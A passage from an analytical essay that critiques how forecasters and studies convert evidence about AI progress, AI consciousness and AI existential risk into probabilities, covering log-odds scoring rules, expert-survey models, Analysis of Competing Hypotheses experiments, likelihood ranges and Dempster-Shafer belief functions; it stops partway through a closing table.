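The institute gives only a short list of reasons for moving from these summaries to the three percentages. It assigns Plateau 5% because all four drivers show strong progress, investment is high and, in its view, no serious researcher predicts stagnation. It assigns Accelerated Pace 45% because of company leaders' timelines, early signs that AI is speeding up its own development, possible new architectures, and high investment. Continued Pace gets 50% because it extrapolates current trends. The institute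 gives no priors, likelihoods or weights, and no range around any percentage.

A reader therefore can't tell from the published percentages how strong the institute thinks its evidence is. If it started with one third on each projection, the 21 signals favoured Continued Pace over Plateau by 10 to 1, but if it already had 50% on Continued Pace and 5% on Plateau, they favoured neither over the other.

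The low figure for Plateau is defensible even without a calculation. Plateau requires progress to stall more or less now, and the benchmark record is strong evidence against that. A slowdown that began in 2028 would not count, because models would by then be well ahead of today's.

The split between Continued Pace and Accelerated Pace is much less reliable. It also matters for the institute's advice, because the institute marks five of its 33 policy measures, including contingency plans for rapid job losses, as needed only under Accelerated Pace.

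One problem is double counting. SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems with the faulty tests, appears under both agents and research automation, with the same score of 79.2%. Suppose a new score favours Accelerated Pace over Continued Pace by 1.5 to 1. Leaving Plateau aside, Accelerated Pace starts at 47% and rises to 57% if the score counts once, or 67% if it counts twice. The institute publishes no arithmetic, so nobody can check which it would do. Anthropic's report that AI writes about 90% of its code also appears as a signal of its own, as evidence that AI is improving AI, and in the summary of that driver. The institute acknowledges that its drivers depend on each other, but it treats this as a sign that progress may compound and doesn't discount the overlapping evidence.

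The thresholds are also inconsistent. For agents, the SWE-bench threshold for Accelerated Pace is 95% in its description but 90% in the summary of the same driver. The institute also lists 50,000 robots in commercial use as a reason to raise its probability of Accelerated Pace, even though Continued Pace already involves deploying more than 50,000 humanoid robots a year by 2028.

Of the eight events on that list, five would raise the probability of Accelerated Pace, two would raise Plateau, one has an effect that depends on context, and none would raise Continued Pace. But a forecaster who would raise Accelerated Pace if an event happened should lower it a little each quarter that passes without it. The institute's quarterly reviews could make this correction, although its written procedure starts when a trigger event occurs.

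Several signals measure how much people use AI, even though the projections concern only what AI can do. For example, the institute cites a Deloitte survey in which the share of enterprises that had moved an agent project from pilot to production rose from 23% in 2024 to 67% in 2026. The institute says that under Plateau, the adoption of existing systems would be the main source of change. We should therefore expect deployment to grow under all three projections, so the likelihood ratio for that growth is probably close to 1. The institute puts 50% on Continued Pace partly because this "accounts for" adoption constraints, but by its own definitions those constraints can't affect which projection is true.

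The confidence ratings describe how reliable the measurements are. Spending on data centres gets "High" because investment data are public (though the entry gives 2026 investment as both $600 billion or more and $350 billion or more). Even a perfectly accurate figure would not help choose between Continued Pace and Accelerated Pace if companies would spend the same amount under both. The institute would need a second rating for each signal, stating how much more probable the signal is under one projection than under another.

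### Adding up the quality of sources

The AI 2050 study, self-published online, uses an explicit rule to turn 120 sources into six probabilities (*Chapter 8*). The probabilities answer six either-or questions about the future (*Chapter 6*), such as whether artificial general intelligence will emerge and whether AI will displace workers faster than new jobs appear.

Every hypothesis starts at 50%, which is a log-odds of zero. Each source has a quality score between 0 and 1, based on its authority, methodology, recency and replication. A source that supports the hypothesis adds this amount to the log-odds, in natural logarithms:

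(quality − 0.5) × relevance

A source that opposes the hypothesis subtracts the same amount. After the last source, the rule converts the log-odds back into a probability.

*Chapter 8* prints Bayes' rule above this procedure, but the procedure contains no likelihoods. The only thing that matters about a source's findings is which side they favour. A source with a quality of 0.75 and a relevance of 1 adds 0.25, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1.28, whether it found overwhelming evidence or a faint hint. For twenty such sources on the same side:

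20 × 0.25 = 5; e⁵ / (1 + e⁵) = 99.3%

Twenty faint hints thus make a hypothesis almost certain. If they were correlated at 0.6, the dependence formula would count them as 1.6 sources, and the resulting probability would be 60%. The rule also underweights strong evidence. If relevance can't exceed 1, a perfect source adds at most 0.5, so a decisive experiment counts for no more than two of those hints.

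A weak source can push the probability the wrong way. Supporting evidence with a quality of 0.4 adds −0.1 and lowers the hypothesis from 50% to 47.5%, while opposing evidence of the same quality raises it. Evidence from a poor source should move a probability very little, and not in the wrong direction. This could have happened in practice, because *Appendix C*, the study's list of sources, sets the minimum score at 0.4 and lists 27 of the 120 sources between 0.4 and 0.59. It would be better to estimate a likelihood ratio for each finding and use quality only to move that ratio closer to 1.

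The quality scores differ between documents because *Chapter 8* gives authority 40% of the score and replication 10%, while *Appendix C* gives them 30% and 20%. One source, testimony to Congress in which OpenAI's chief executive called general intelligence possible within the decade, scores 0.76 with the chapter's weights and 0.715 with the appendix's. It would therefore move the log-odds about a fifth further with the chapter's weights. Neither set of weights accounts for the likelihood that he would have said much the same even if the claim were false.

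The two documents contain enough data to apply the rule to all six hypotheses, assuming every source has a relevance of 1. The table takes the number of sources on each side from *Appendix C* and their average quality from *Chapter 8*.

| Hypothesis | Sources for | Sources against | Result of the rule | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress keeps accelerating | 28 | 3 | 99.9% | 91.1% |
| General intelligence emerges | 8 | 10 | 40% | 44.3% |
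| AI complements workers | 11 | 13 | 23% | 25.1% |
| AI development is safe | 12 | 7 | 84% | 59.7% |
| Development stays distributed | 5 | 11 | 10% | 22.1% |
| Democratic institutions govern AI | 8 | 4 | 69% | 36.1% |

Lower relevance scores would pull the results towards 50%, which could explain most of the differences. The last row is harder to explain, because the published figure is on the other side of 50%. *Appendix C* has twice as many sources for democratic governance as for authoritarian drift, of similar average quality. A result of 36.1% would require the authoritarian sources to be more than three times as relevant as the democratic ones. The study may also have used a different list, since *Chapter 8* reports 24 sources on governance and *Appendix C* has only 12.

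To estimate its uncertainty, the study draws sources at random from its list 1,000 times and recalculates the probabilities. This method can't detect an error that all the sources share. With the twenty identical sources above, every draw would give 99.3%, so the interval would have zero width. The study also checks that its results are stable when it leaves out one source. In the same example, leaving one out would lower the probability from 99.3% to 99.1%, so the result would look stable even though all twenty sources are weak evidence.

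Some of the study's conclusions are too strong even given its own intervals. *Chapter 8* says that for four of the hypotheses the direction is clear and only the magnitude is uncertain. Two of these are safe development, at 59.7% with a 95% interval 49.7 percentage points wide, and democratic governance, at 36.1% with an interval 48.7 points wide. If the intervals are symmetric, they run from about 35% to 85% and from about 12% to 60%. Both include 50%, so neither rules out the opposite direction.

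The intervals need not be symmetric, and two others in the same table can't be, because symmetric intervals would extend below 0% or above 100%. But to exclude 50%, the safety interval would have to reach at least 99.7%, and the governance interval would have to start at 1.3% or lower. *Chapter 6* lists the safety result under "Genuine Uncertainties". The study's case is stronger on jobs, where an estimate of 25.1% and an interval 37 points wide give a range of about 7% to 44%.

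### Averaging over rival theories

People sometimes disagree about what would count as evidence. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) face this problem in assessing whether AI systems are conscious, in the sense of having subjective experience. They calculate a probability under each of 13 rival views, which they call stances.

The model's lowest layer consists of 206 indicators, which are fairly specific properties, such as whether a system is made mainly of carbon compounds or how well it solves a set of visual puzzles. The indicators are evidence for about 70 subfeatures, which are evidence for 20 general features, such as intelligence or having a model of oneself. Each stance determines which features are signs of consciousness. The main sign is resemblance to living organisms under the Biological Analogy stance, and rich, interconnected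 internal processing under Cognitive Complexity.

Two ratings determine how strongly a feature counts. Its "support" is how much more common it is among conscious systems than among others, and its "demandingness" is how rare it is among systems that are not conscious. The model turns these into likelihood ratios, of which these are examples:

| Support | Demandingness | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
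|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming | Overwhelmingly demanding | 45 | 0.1 |
| Strong | Strongly demanding | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Strong | Strongly undemanding | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| None | Any | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, most systems have the feature whether they are conscious or not. Finding it therefore barely changes the odds of consciousness, but its absence reduces them by a factor of seven. The AI 2050 rule can't represent this asymmetry, because it would add or subtract the same amount in both cases.

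Shiller and colleagues collected 16 expert surveys on the language models of 2024, of which six were complete. If the experts on average give an indicator an 80% chance of being present, it is present in about 80% of the scoring model's runs. Every stance starts from a 1/6 prior probability of consciousness. The median posteriors ranged from 0.02 (Biological Analogy and one other stance) to 0.57 (Cognitive Complexity), and four of the 13 stances ended above the prior. With the stances weighted equally, the overall probability was 0.08, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.43, or moderate evidence against consciousness. With the same prior, the result was 0.85 for humans, 0.47 for chickens and 0.006 for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed fixed scripts.

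The layers help to limit double counting. Shiller and colleagues give the example of 20 tests of a system's grammar and only two of whether it grasps meaning. If all 22 were direct evidence of linguistic ability, the grammar tests would dominate. In the model, the 20 tests can at most establish that the system is good at grammar, which then counts as one piece of evidence. If being good at grammar favours linguistic ability by 3 to 1, no number of grammar tests can raise the ratio above 3. A forecaster could group coding benchmarks in the same way. The model still treats features within a stance as independent, which Shiller and colleagues consider implausible.

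They also tried weighting the stances by plausibility, using ratings from 13 experts, and again got 0.08. The result didn't change because the experts disagreed so much that their average ratings were fairly even. For example, two gave Biological Analogy 0 out of 10 and three gave it 9. Weights can still matter, since accepting only Biological Analogy gives 0.02 and accepting only Cognitive Complexity gives 0.57.

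Shiller and colleagues describe the overall result as a weighted average, but 0.08 is too low to be the average of the 13 stances. Four of them are above 1/6, one of those is at 0.57, and the other nine are at about 0.02 or more. The average is therefore at least:

(0.57 + 3 × 0.167 + 9 × 0.02) / 13 = 0.096

The reported figure is a median, presumably of all the stances' runs pooled together, so it barely depends on how high the most favourable stances score. If the figure for Cognitive Complexity had been 0.99 instead of 0.57, the average would have risen by about 0.03, while the pooled median would hardly have moved. The average is the appropriate figure for someone who gives each stance an equal chance of being right.

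The choice of prior matters more. Shiller and colleagues picked 1/6 because it makes the differences between systems easy to see, and they warn against concluding that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious. The same ratio of 0.43 would turn a prior of 1% into 0.4%, 50% into 30%, and 90% into 80%.

Even these figures are only approximate, because when a model averages probabilities, the overall likelihood ratio changes with the prior. For example, the two most extreme stances have likelihood ratios of 0.10 and 6.6. From a prior of 1/6, they give probabilities of 0.02 and 0.57, which average 0.295, so the evidence seems to favour consciousness. From a prior of 50%, they give 0.09 and 0.87, which average 0.48, so the same evidence seems to count slightly against it. Averaging log-odds instead would give a combined ratio of 0.82 whatever the prior.

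Shiller and colleagues tried five settings of the prior and report that the overall direction held. They are right to regard the direction as more robust than the number. But the averaging does not guarantee that the direction will hold, so anyone who adapts the method would have to repeat the test.

The number of levels in the verbal scale also affects the strength of the results. When Shiller and colleagues merged the nine levels of support and demandingness into five, the direction of the results and the order of the systems stayed similar. But under Global Workspace Theory, the probability that humans are conscious fell from about 0.80 to 0.4, even though the evidence about humans was the same. With a prior of 1/6, the implied likelihood ratio fell from 20 to 3.3.

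### Experiments on a scoring matrix

It is hard to check whether any of these schemes improves people's judgements, but psychologists have tested an older method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer of the CIA developed it for intelligence analysts. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes how ACH works in a common software version.

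The analyst draws up a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. She rates each item's credibility and relevance as high, medium or low. Then she works row by row, rating how consistent the item is with each hypothesis, from very consistent to very inconsistent. Only inconsistent ratings affect a hypothesis's score, and they lower it. In the version that Karvetski and Mandel tested, an item could take up to 4 points off a hypothesis, depending on the item's credibility and relevance. The hypothesis that loses the fewest points ranks as the most probable.

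Heuer counted only inconsistencies because he thought evidence can refute a hypothesis but never confirm it. Under Bayes' rule, this discards information. In the previous section's calculation, the technical evidence had a probability of 0.6 under Rapid change and 0.4 under Gradual change. Few analysts would call it inconsistent with either, so neither hypothesis would lose points, and the scores would not reflect the ratio of 1.5. The method also has no formula for turning points into probabilities, and it does not define "consistent". One analyst might take it to mean the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, and another the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

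Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates six invented cases of graffiti. In each, the suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check that made one of the two "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants with NATO-style reliability ratings. Randomly chosen participants had to use ACH, and the rest could reason as they liked. Before seeing the cases, all participants stated the probability they attached to each phrase and rating, which let the researchers calculate what Bayes' rule implied for each person.

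Their own illustration shows how this works. A participant takes "likely" to mean 75%, and thinks that the top-rated informant is right 95% of the time and the low-rated one 55%. The background check and the low-rated informant point to a street artist, but the top-rated informant says gang member. The odds of a street artist are then:

3 × (0.55 / 0.45) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.19

That is a probability of 16% for street artist and 84% for gang member. The participant answers 40% for street artist and 70% for gang member. Those answers are too cautious and add up to 110%.

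The real participants made both mistakes, with or without ACH. Their two probabilities added up to between 113% and 121% on average, and the excess was largest in the cases with the strongest evidence. Even after the researchers rescaled the answers to add up to 100%, the answers were on average only 13 percentage points from an even chance, compared with 33 points under Bayes' rule.

Part of that second gap may come from how people use round numbers. Nearly a third of the participants gave at least one phrase or rating a probability of 0% or 100%, which the researchers changed to 0.01% or 99.99%. An informant who is right 99.99% of the time has a likelihood ratio of almost 10,000, so a person who said "100%" loosely would look far too cautious afterwards.

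ACH did not help on any of the measures that Karvetski and Mandel compared, and it may have made people slightly less consistent. The six cases formed three pairs, and the cases in each pair were identical except that the two hypotheses were swapped. Answers within a pair differed by 22 points on average with ACH and 18 without it, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

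The matrix did reveal that participants gave weight to uninformative claims. If a participant thinks an informant is right half the time, the informant's claim should have no effect. Yet in the ACH ratings, such a claim had about 32% of the effect of one the participant considered certain. Karvetski and Mandel point out that three such informants could then cancel out one excellent source. They can't say whether ACH caused the error, because the control group did not fill in these ratings.

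The participants in the experiment were not intelligence analysts, and their only preparation for the method was a one-slide overview, followed by instructions at each step. Experienced users might do better. The invented cases had no true answer, so the researchers could measure consistency but not accuracy.

Earlier tests, which Karvetski and Mandel summarise, covered some of these gaps. In a 2018 experiment, intelligence analysts who used ACH were less coherent than a control group and marginally less accurate. A later paper on the same experiment found that the ACH group had also made less use of background frequencies. Because the two papers share an experiment, they should not count as independent failures. In a separate 2019 study, Whitesmith found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A 2008 study had only 24 participants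 in four groups, too few to support firm conclusions.

Another experiment, from 2020, is the most relevant to evidence about AI. People who used ACH rated two perfectly correlated clues as though they were independent, and they did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. The matrix has a row for each item but nowhere to record that two rows repeat each other, so an analyst could easily enter the same SWE-bench score twice. In the same experiment, averages of several people's judgements were more accurate before they used ACH than after, although ACH users' individual accuracy did not differ significantly from the control group's.

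Mandel took part in most of these studies, so they may share a design weakness. Together they do not support the view, common in intelligence agencies, that such techniques probably help and almost certainly do no harm, but they do not establish that ACH is harmful either.

Short training in Bayesian reasoning has had more encouraging results. In a 2015 study by Mandel, intelligence analysts judged the probabilities of two hypotheses in eight problems and then chose one in each. Only 53% always chose the hypothesis they had just called more probable. After a brief lesson with tree diagrams that break a problem into numbers of cases, 83% did. This too tests consistency, not accuracy, and the study did not compare the lesson with ACH.

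## When the evidence does not fix a single probability

The methods so far all produce a probability, however rough. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore such estimates of human extinction from AI. Other writers would replace the single probability with a numerical range or separate numerical measures of the evidence on each side.

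### Estimates of existential risk

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by appealing to past cases, a theory or her own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for the risk of human extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Forecasters of extinction from AI have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these involved building a superintelligent system or losing control of one.

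A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size increases. No comparable model exists for technological progress and how governments respond to it.

When the evidence does not fix a single probability, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

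A track record normally helps to decide whom to trust, but it can hide large errors about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart by the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy.

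The number is so large partly because the two people in this thought experiment forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would give a 95% chance that the better forecaster scored better. About 1,100 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. This kind of bias is therefore detectable in principle, but nobody has a thousand resolved questions about rare catastrophes.

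Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using probabilities for unique events to justify costly restrictions, because a government owes the public an explanation that the forecaster cannot supply. They accept such probabilities in principle and agree that they may help companies. They also think forecasts of AI milestones, including economic effects, are useful, because a forecaster can build a track record on them. Slowdown, Gradual change and Rapid change are closer to such milestones than to extinction, provided that their boundaries are defined numerically.

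The most direct reply is Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she was not neutral. She mainly argues that people who refuse to give probabilities still make claims about the future, but in vaguer words. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and Hickman asks how large that increase would be.

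She also values forecasts for how they change. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They gave 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for tracking forecasts, but events settled that question within three months, and an extinction forecast for 2100 can't be checked that quickly.

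Another of her examples supports using numbers, perhaps more strongly than she intended. She imagines someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day. The same person gives such an attack a 1% chance. The attack scenario alone then contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's estimate of the total risk. Nobody could have found this contradiction if the person had only called the risk "negligible" and the attack "unlikely".

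Hickman concedes that estimates of existential risk differ enormously and that much of this comes from people's worldviews, as the adversarial collaboration found. She thinks the exact spread of estimates matters less to policymakers than the warning signs that forecasters identify along the way. People still disagree about whether a government may act on an estimate that nobody can justify to a sceptic.

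The lack of a single probability matters less if the right policy is the same across a wide range of estimates. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance that we develop technology within a decade that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the same 1% would also seem to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, because billions of lives are at stake. The difference between 1% and 0.01% may not matter much when setting a research budget, but it probably does when deciding whether to ban AI development.

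### Ranges of likelihoods

A forecaster who cannot defend an exact likelihood ratio can often defend a range. Suppose that Rapid change has a prior of 0.30, and that the evidence is somewhere between half as probable and three times as probable under Rapid change as under its rivals taken together. Then:

Lowest odds: 0.30 / 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.21, a probability of 0.18

Highest odds: 0.30 / 0.70 × 3 = 1.29, a probability of 0.56

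The posterior lies between 0.18 and 0.56. The prior is inside this interval because the range of ratios includes 1, so the evidence could raise or lower the probability. If the forecaster could rule out ratios below 1.2, the interval would shrink to 0.34 to 0.56, and she would at least know that the probability should rise.

In *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*, Halpern and Pucella use coins to study such ranges. Alice has a two-headed coin and one that lands heads with probability 0.75. Bob has a fair coin. Alice picks one of her coins, then Zoe tosses either that coin or Bob's, and it lands heads. The likelihood ratio in favour of Alice's coin is 1 / 0.5 = 2 if she picked the two-headed coin and 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 if she picked the other. When nobody knows how Alice chooses, Halpern and Pucella keep both values. With even prior odds, the probability that Zoe tossed Alice's coin is then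 either 2/3 or 3/5.

Adding the likelihoods of two versions of one hypothesis, instead of averaging them, overstates the evidence for that hypothesis. Suppose someone treats Alice's two coins as separate hypotheses, divides each of the three likelihoods (1, 0.75 and 0.5) by their total, and adds Alice's two shares. The result is 7/9, which makes the evidence for Alice look stronger than if she had certainly used the two-headed coin. Anyone who splits Rapid change into several versions can make the same mistake.

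One unknown fact often affects several likelihoods at once. Suppose Bob also has a second coin, which lands heads one time in three. If he and Alice choose their coins separately, the ratio for heads can be as low as 1.5 or as high as 3. But if they agree to use either the two-headed coin and the fair coin, or the two biased coins, the ratio can only be 2 or 2.25.

The same thing happens with a benchmark when nobody knows whether its problems leaked into the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a high score has a probability of 0.6 under Rapid change and 0.4 under Gradual change without a leak, and 0.9 and 0.8 with one. The ratios are then 1.5 and 1.125, so the score favours Rapid change either way. A forecaster who wrote down separate ranges, 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.8, would get ratios from 0.75 to 2.25 and wrongly conclude that the score might favour Gradual change.

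With three or more hypotheses, the simplest formula for the limits of the posterior can make the interval too wide. In one example by Halpern and Pucella, the true limits are 1/5 and 1/2, but the formula gives 1/6 and 5/9. It is safer to calculate the posterior for every possible combination of extreme likelihoods and take the lowest and highest results. The earlier range of 20% to 48% for Rapid change came from a smaller calculation of this kind, which compared rival readings of the same conflict.

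Ranges can widen as evidence accumulates. Two independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio between 0.5 and 3, have a joint ratio between 0.25 and 9. From a prior of 0.30, the posterior could then be anywhere between 0.10 and 0.79. If a forecaster gives every finding a range that extends well to both sides of 1, her posterior range will keep widening as she collects more evidence.

### Belief and plausibility

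In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, an issue brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes measuring ignorance separately. The brief uses Dempster-Shafer theory, in which "belief" in an outcome is the strength of the evidence for it, and "plausibility" is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

Lohn explains belief and plausibility with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. Only one face certainly has a star, so the belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Four faces could have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. The three visible faces alone would give a probability of 1/3.

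The die's three numbers form the triplet [C, N, I] = [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], where C is certainty for the outcome, N is certainty against it and I is ignorance. Belief in the outcome is C, and its plausibility is C + I.

The same probability can represent very different states of knowledge. Lohn divides belief among catastrophe (C), no catastrophe (N) and the unknown, then calculates the probability of catastrophe as C / (C + N). The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] therefore both give 25%, although the first describes an expert who thinks she knows everything relevant and the second describes one who knows almost nothing. By the same formula, the two sides in the adversarial collaboration could have had equal belief in catastrophe, even though their initial probabilities differed by a factor of 250. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much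 is unknown.

However, high plausibility is easy to misread. In the second triplet, catastrophe has a plausibility of 0.997, but "no catastrophe" has a plausibility of 0.999. Lohn expects that large plausibility numbers may motivate stronger policy. They should do so only if policymakers see the figures for both outcomes, because every outcome is fully plausible under total ignorance.

### Combining two experts

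Suppose that two experts put catastrophe at 15% and 20%. An analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they are certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Lohn multiplies the experts' numbers to find how far they agree:

Both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

Both against: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

In conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

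Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042 for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves belief at 0.03 and raises plausibility to 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

When two experts put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20% and neither admits any ignorance, Dempster's rule combines their estimates into 4.2%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer with a prior of 50%, so Dempster's rule treats both experts as having found independent evidence against catastrophe. If they had instead started from 5% and found independent evidence for catastrophe, Bayes' rule would give 46%. The difference comes entirely from the prior, which neither expert has stated.

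Both rules assume that the experts bring independent evidence. If they have read the same articles and judged them differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling. With equal weights, the analyst multiplies the two experts' values for each part of the triplet, takes the square root of each product, and rescales the results to add up to 1. When neither expert assigns any probability to ignorance, this is the same as averaging their log-odds, and here it gives about 17%. It makes sense for the result to fall between the two estimates, because the second expert has added another reading of the articles but no new evidence.

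Lohn adds that the order in which experts enter the pool makes no difference. That is true if the analyst keeps track of their weights. If she instead pools them two at a time with equal weights, the last expert to join gets half of the total weight.

The next table also covers two other ways to read the experts' statements. In one, everything they do not assign to catastrophe counts as ignorance. In the other, the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, so 70% of each triplet becomes ignorance.

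| Reading of the estimates | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder is certainty against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Remainder is certainty against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Remainder is certainty against | Logarithmic pooling | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |
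| Remainder is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |

Dempster's and Yager's rules nearly agree when the experts are only 30% reliable, because the conflict between the experts' statements is then small (0.026 instead of 0.29). Logarithmic pooling still gives a lower belief and a higher plausibility than either rule. Across the table, the same two statements lead to beliefs from 0.03 to 0.32.

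### Where the calculations break down

The formula C / (C + N) fails when there is no evidence against an outcome. An expert with slight evidence for catastrophe, none against it and 99% ignorance has the triplet [0.01, 0, 0.99], so the formula gives her a probability of 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. The expert at 15% whose remainder is ignorance would also get a probability of 1. The formula leaves ignorance out, although Lohn comments that ignorance works like a prior of 0.5. Dividing the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give the first expert a probability of 0.505, which is not absurd but still assumes an even prior.

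Logarithmic pooling has a similar problem with zeros. For example, one expert might assign 0.15 to belief in catastrophe, 0 to belief against it and 0.85 to ignorance, while another assigns 0.2, 0.8 and 0. Multiplying by the zeros removes the last two parts, and rescaling then raises belief in catastrophe to 1, even though neither expert put it above 0.2.

Dempster's rule can also produce certainty from strong disagreement. *Zadeh Example*, which demonstrates a statistics package, gives a well-known case from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. A second doctor gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it certain. Similarly, if one forecaster put 99% on Slowdown, another put 99% on Rapid change,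 and both put their remaining 1% on Gradual change, the rule would make Gradual change certain.

Yager's rule avoids this result by giving the tumour a belief of only 0.0001 and assigning the rest to ignorance. But the result also arises partly because each doctor ruled out a diagnosis completely. Bayes' rule would also make the tumour certain if the doctors had independent evidence and the three diagnoses were equally probable beforehand. If each doctor had moved one percentage point from the favoured diagnosis to the excluded one, Dempster's rule would put the tumour at about 0.5%.

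Yager's rule has its own weakness. With three or more experts, the same evidence can give different results depending on the order in which the analyst combines it. Suppose that another expert also says 20%, and that all three assign the remaining probability to no catastrophe. If the analyst adds this expert last, belief in catastrophe is 0.064. If she combines the two experts at 20% first and adds the one at 15% last, it is 0.054.

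Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming, and refers readers to *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) for the paradoxes. Lohn responds that no technique suits every problem, and that people who debate AI risk give too little thought to how they handle conflicting evidence. Lohn also accepts that experts may judge belief less accurately than probability because they have had less practice, but it may be easier to judge an expert's reliability than whether a claim is true.

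Lohn's main aim in the brief is to help people communicate risk more clearly, rather than to improve accuracy. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong it is against it. This advice does not depend on any of the combination rules. But it would not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, because an expert can make up numbers for the strength of the evidence as easily as a probability.

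### From belief back to likelihood

A more basic criticism is that belief measures the wrong thing. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, interprets it as the probability that the evidence proves a statement, rather than the probability that the statement is true. An engineer with a broken circuit normally wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, which is much more useful than the probability that she can prove the fault.

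Acting on the probability of proof can lead to foolish decisions. In one of Pearl's examples, Mary has made a sandwich with either ham or turkey. Peter guesses the filling by tossing a coin, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. If Paul knew the filling, his belief in winning would be 1/2, whether it was ham or turkey. But while he doesn't know, neither result of the toss guarantees a win, so his belief is 0. If Paul made decisions by belief, he would pay to learn the filling, even though the answer could not change his chances.

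Dempster's rule can also give a single probability when the evidence supports only a range. In one example, one of three prisoners is guilty, each with probability 1/3. Prisoner 1 asks the jailer to name another prisoner who is innocent, and the jailer names prisoner 2. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named prisoner 2 or prisoner 3, and nobody knows how he would choose. The probability that prisoner 1 is guilty is therefore between 0 and 1/2, and the method of likelihood ranges gives the same result. Dempster's rule sets both belief and plausibility at exactly 1/2, as if the jailer were certain to name prisoner 2 whenever he had the choice.

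Lohn quotes Pearl's praise of belief functions as "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In the next sentence, Pearl adds that the available methods cannot use this richness when combining evidence for a decision, and that simpler likelihood-based methods challenge them. Not everyone accepts that belief functions must prove themselves against simpler methods. *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* (1992) contrasts this demand with the view that researchers should develop the different theories in parallel and learn where each works best.

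The two approaches are easier to reconcile than this dispute suggests. Pearl thinks that belief functions may be useful for interpreting what people say. Someone who says "I think so, but I'm only 20% sure" usually wants to make the listener more confident, not less. Pearl translates support of strength p, with the rest ignorance, into a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − p), which is 1.25 here. For a full triplet, the ratio is:

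(C + I) / (N + I)

The expert with slight evidence and 99% ignorance now has a ratio of 1 / 0.99 = 1.01. Someone with a prior of 30% would move to 30.2%, instead of to certainty.

The translation also shows how much the result depends on the answers to Lohn's two extra questions. If the experts at 15% and 20% have independent evidence and the remainder is ignorance, their combined ratio is 1 / (0.85 × 0.8) = 1.47, which is weak evidence for catastrophe. If the remainder is certainty against catastrophe, the ratio is 0.03 / 0.68 = 0.044, which is strong evidence against it. After hearing the same two percentages, a policymaker with a prior of 5% would move to 7.2% in the first case and to 0.2% in the second.

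## How to report direction and certainty

Suppose that a study raises someone's probability of Rapid change from 5% to 15%. She can truthfully write that the evidence supports Rapid change, because the result was more than three times as probable under that hypothesis as under its rivals taken together. A hurried reader may conclude that Rapid change is now probable, that its economic effects will be huge, or that the study was a good one. None of this follows. Each is a separate claim and depends on something different:

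| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
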